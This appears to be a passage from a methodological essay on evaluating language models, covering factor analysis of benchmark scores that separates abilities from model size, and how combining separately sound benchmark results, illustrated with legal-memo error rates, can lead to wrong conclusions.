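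Researchers could test the checklist by giving 20 teams the same definition, having half of them use the checklist, and comparing how well the resulting tests agree with one another and predict, say, customers' complaints. Until someone does this, the case for the checklist is that most of its steps take little effort and make mistakes easier to see. The reviewers agreed poorly about which definitions were contested, which suggests that some of the checklist's questions may be hard to answer consistently.

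### Separating ability from model size

Researchers can also look for abilities in the scores themselves, usually with factor analysis, which explains scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. In language models, the largest factor may mostly reflect model size.

Kearns tried to deal with this by including model size, measured by number of parameters, in the analysis. The only other data were the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes solving logic puzzles, counting objects and detecting sarcasm.

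First, Kearns adjusted the scores for guessing. If guessing gives a score of c and the model scores b, the adjusted score is, apart from rescaling,

log((b − c) / (1 − b)).

On a task with two options, where guessing gives 50%, a score of 75% becomes log(0.25/0.25) = 0 and a score of 90% becomes log(0.40/0.10), or about 1.4. This conversion adjusts for scores rising slowly near the floor and the ceiling.

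The structured capabilities model then has two parts:

y = Lf + e

f = w log n + u.

In the first line, y is a model's list of adjusted scores, f is its level on each of five abilities, L is how much each task depends on each ability, and e is error, including effects specific to a single task. In the second, n is the number of parameters, w is how much size raises each ability, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Two models of equal size can therefore differ in ability, and a model can do badly on one oddly worded task without being less able.

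Of the two older methods, an ordinary factor model includes the first line but omits the second. Observational scaling laws, which predict how models will do on new tasks, summarise the scores without an error term, so they count each task's quirks as ability.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| With a factor model, on measures that penalise complexity (AIC and BIC) | Better with size included |
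| With a factor model, on how closely it reproduces the data | Slightly worse with size included |
| With observational scaling laws, predicting scores on a task left out of the analysis | Average error of 1.16 against 1.47; lower on 12 of 19 tasks |
| With size alone, on the same predictions | Average error of 1.16 against 3.56 |

The advantage over scaling laws could easily be due to chance (p = .637). About 70% of it comes from a single task, which involves working out when someone could have done something. Kearns's significance test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same 19 tasks. Comparing them task by task is more sensitive, but gives a t of only about 1.4, below the usual threshold of about 2.

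Kearns also reports that the new model breaks up the dominant factor. In the ordinary factor model on unadjusted scores, one factor tracked size and accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes this change to including size, but a version with adjusted scores and no size term gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the adjustment probably caused most of the change. All three abilities still rise with size, as they should if size helps.

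No analysis of this kind can choose a definition of social intelligence. One reason is mathematical. For any reversible way R of mixing the factors,

Lf = (LR)(R⁻¹f),

so the mixed version fits the scores exactly as well. If two factors look like understanding and acting, researchers could equally describe the models by the average of the two and the difference between them. They usually pick the version that is easiest to interpret. They can avoid this freedom by specifying beforehand which tasks belong to which ability, but then they have put the definition in themselves.

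The other reason is that the data contain only the tasks somebody included, with no information about what those tasks are for. In Kearns's results, detecting sarcasm was grouped with judging causes and spotting funny misspellings of names, but Wedeck would count reading sarcasm as social intelligence regardless of that grouping. As Dell and Rambachan say of AI-generated measures, a tool can produce candidates and test their implications, but the researcher has to know which question she is asking.

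Even the pattern of abilities may not last. Reynolds cites an analysis by Krakauer in which the largest component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models trained to reason step by step had arrived. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and it covers only four benchmarks. Kearns and Freiesleben draw different conclusions from the differences between models and people. Kearns would build a theory from models' scores, because importing one from human psychology could distort the result. Freiesleben would start from the human theory, because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense. Starting from the human theory is more likely to match what readers take the word to mean, but less likely to describe the models accurately.

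### When sound results don't combine

People usually combine several benchmark results to reach a conclusion such as "this model will be good with our customers". Reynolds argues that even when two results are each well supported, the conclusion someone draws from both may not be.

Sometimes the results of separate studies leave part of a task unmeasured. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a system built on it. These results don't show that the final memos are reliable, because neither study looked for missing cases. If the system overlooks an important case in a fifth of its searches, and the lawyers check only the citations in the memos, a fifth of the memos will still be seriously defective.

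Results can also be about exactly the same thing and still mislead. In this invented example, based on one of Reynolds's, system A has the higher benchmark score and makes fewer errors in its drafts:

| Per 100 memos | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 10 | 30 |
| Usual error | A missing case | An invented citation |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 50% | 95% |
| Memos still wrong after review | 5 | 1.5 |

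Reviewers catch 33.5 of the 40 errors, or 84%. Someone who applied that average to both systems would predict 1.6 bad memos from A and 4.9 from B, and would choose the wrong one. In symbols, the correct calculation is

P(final | score) = Σ P(final | draft, score) × P(draft | score),

where the sum covers every possible state of the draft. The mistake is to leave "score" out of the first term, as though reviewers were equally good at catching every system's errors.

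The same thing could happen with social intelligence. Suppose NICE showed that a model recognises the best response to a situation, and Social Arena showed that annotators like its replies. These results wouldn't establish that the model replies well because it understands people, though readers could easily conclude that. The models that predicted "rock" and didn't play paper had the understanding without using it, and a model could also write pleasant replies while misreading people. To support the conclusion, researchers would have to test both abilities in the same conversations and check whether the replies get worse when the model misunderstands the other person.
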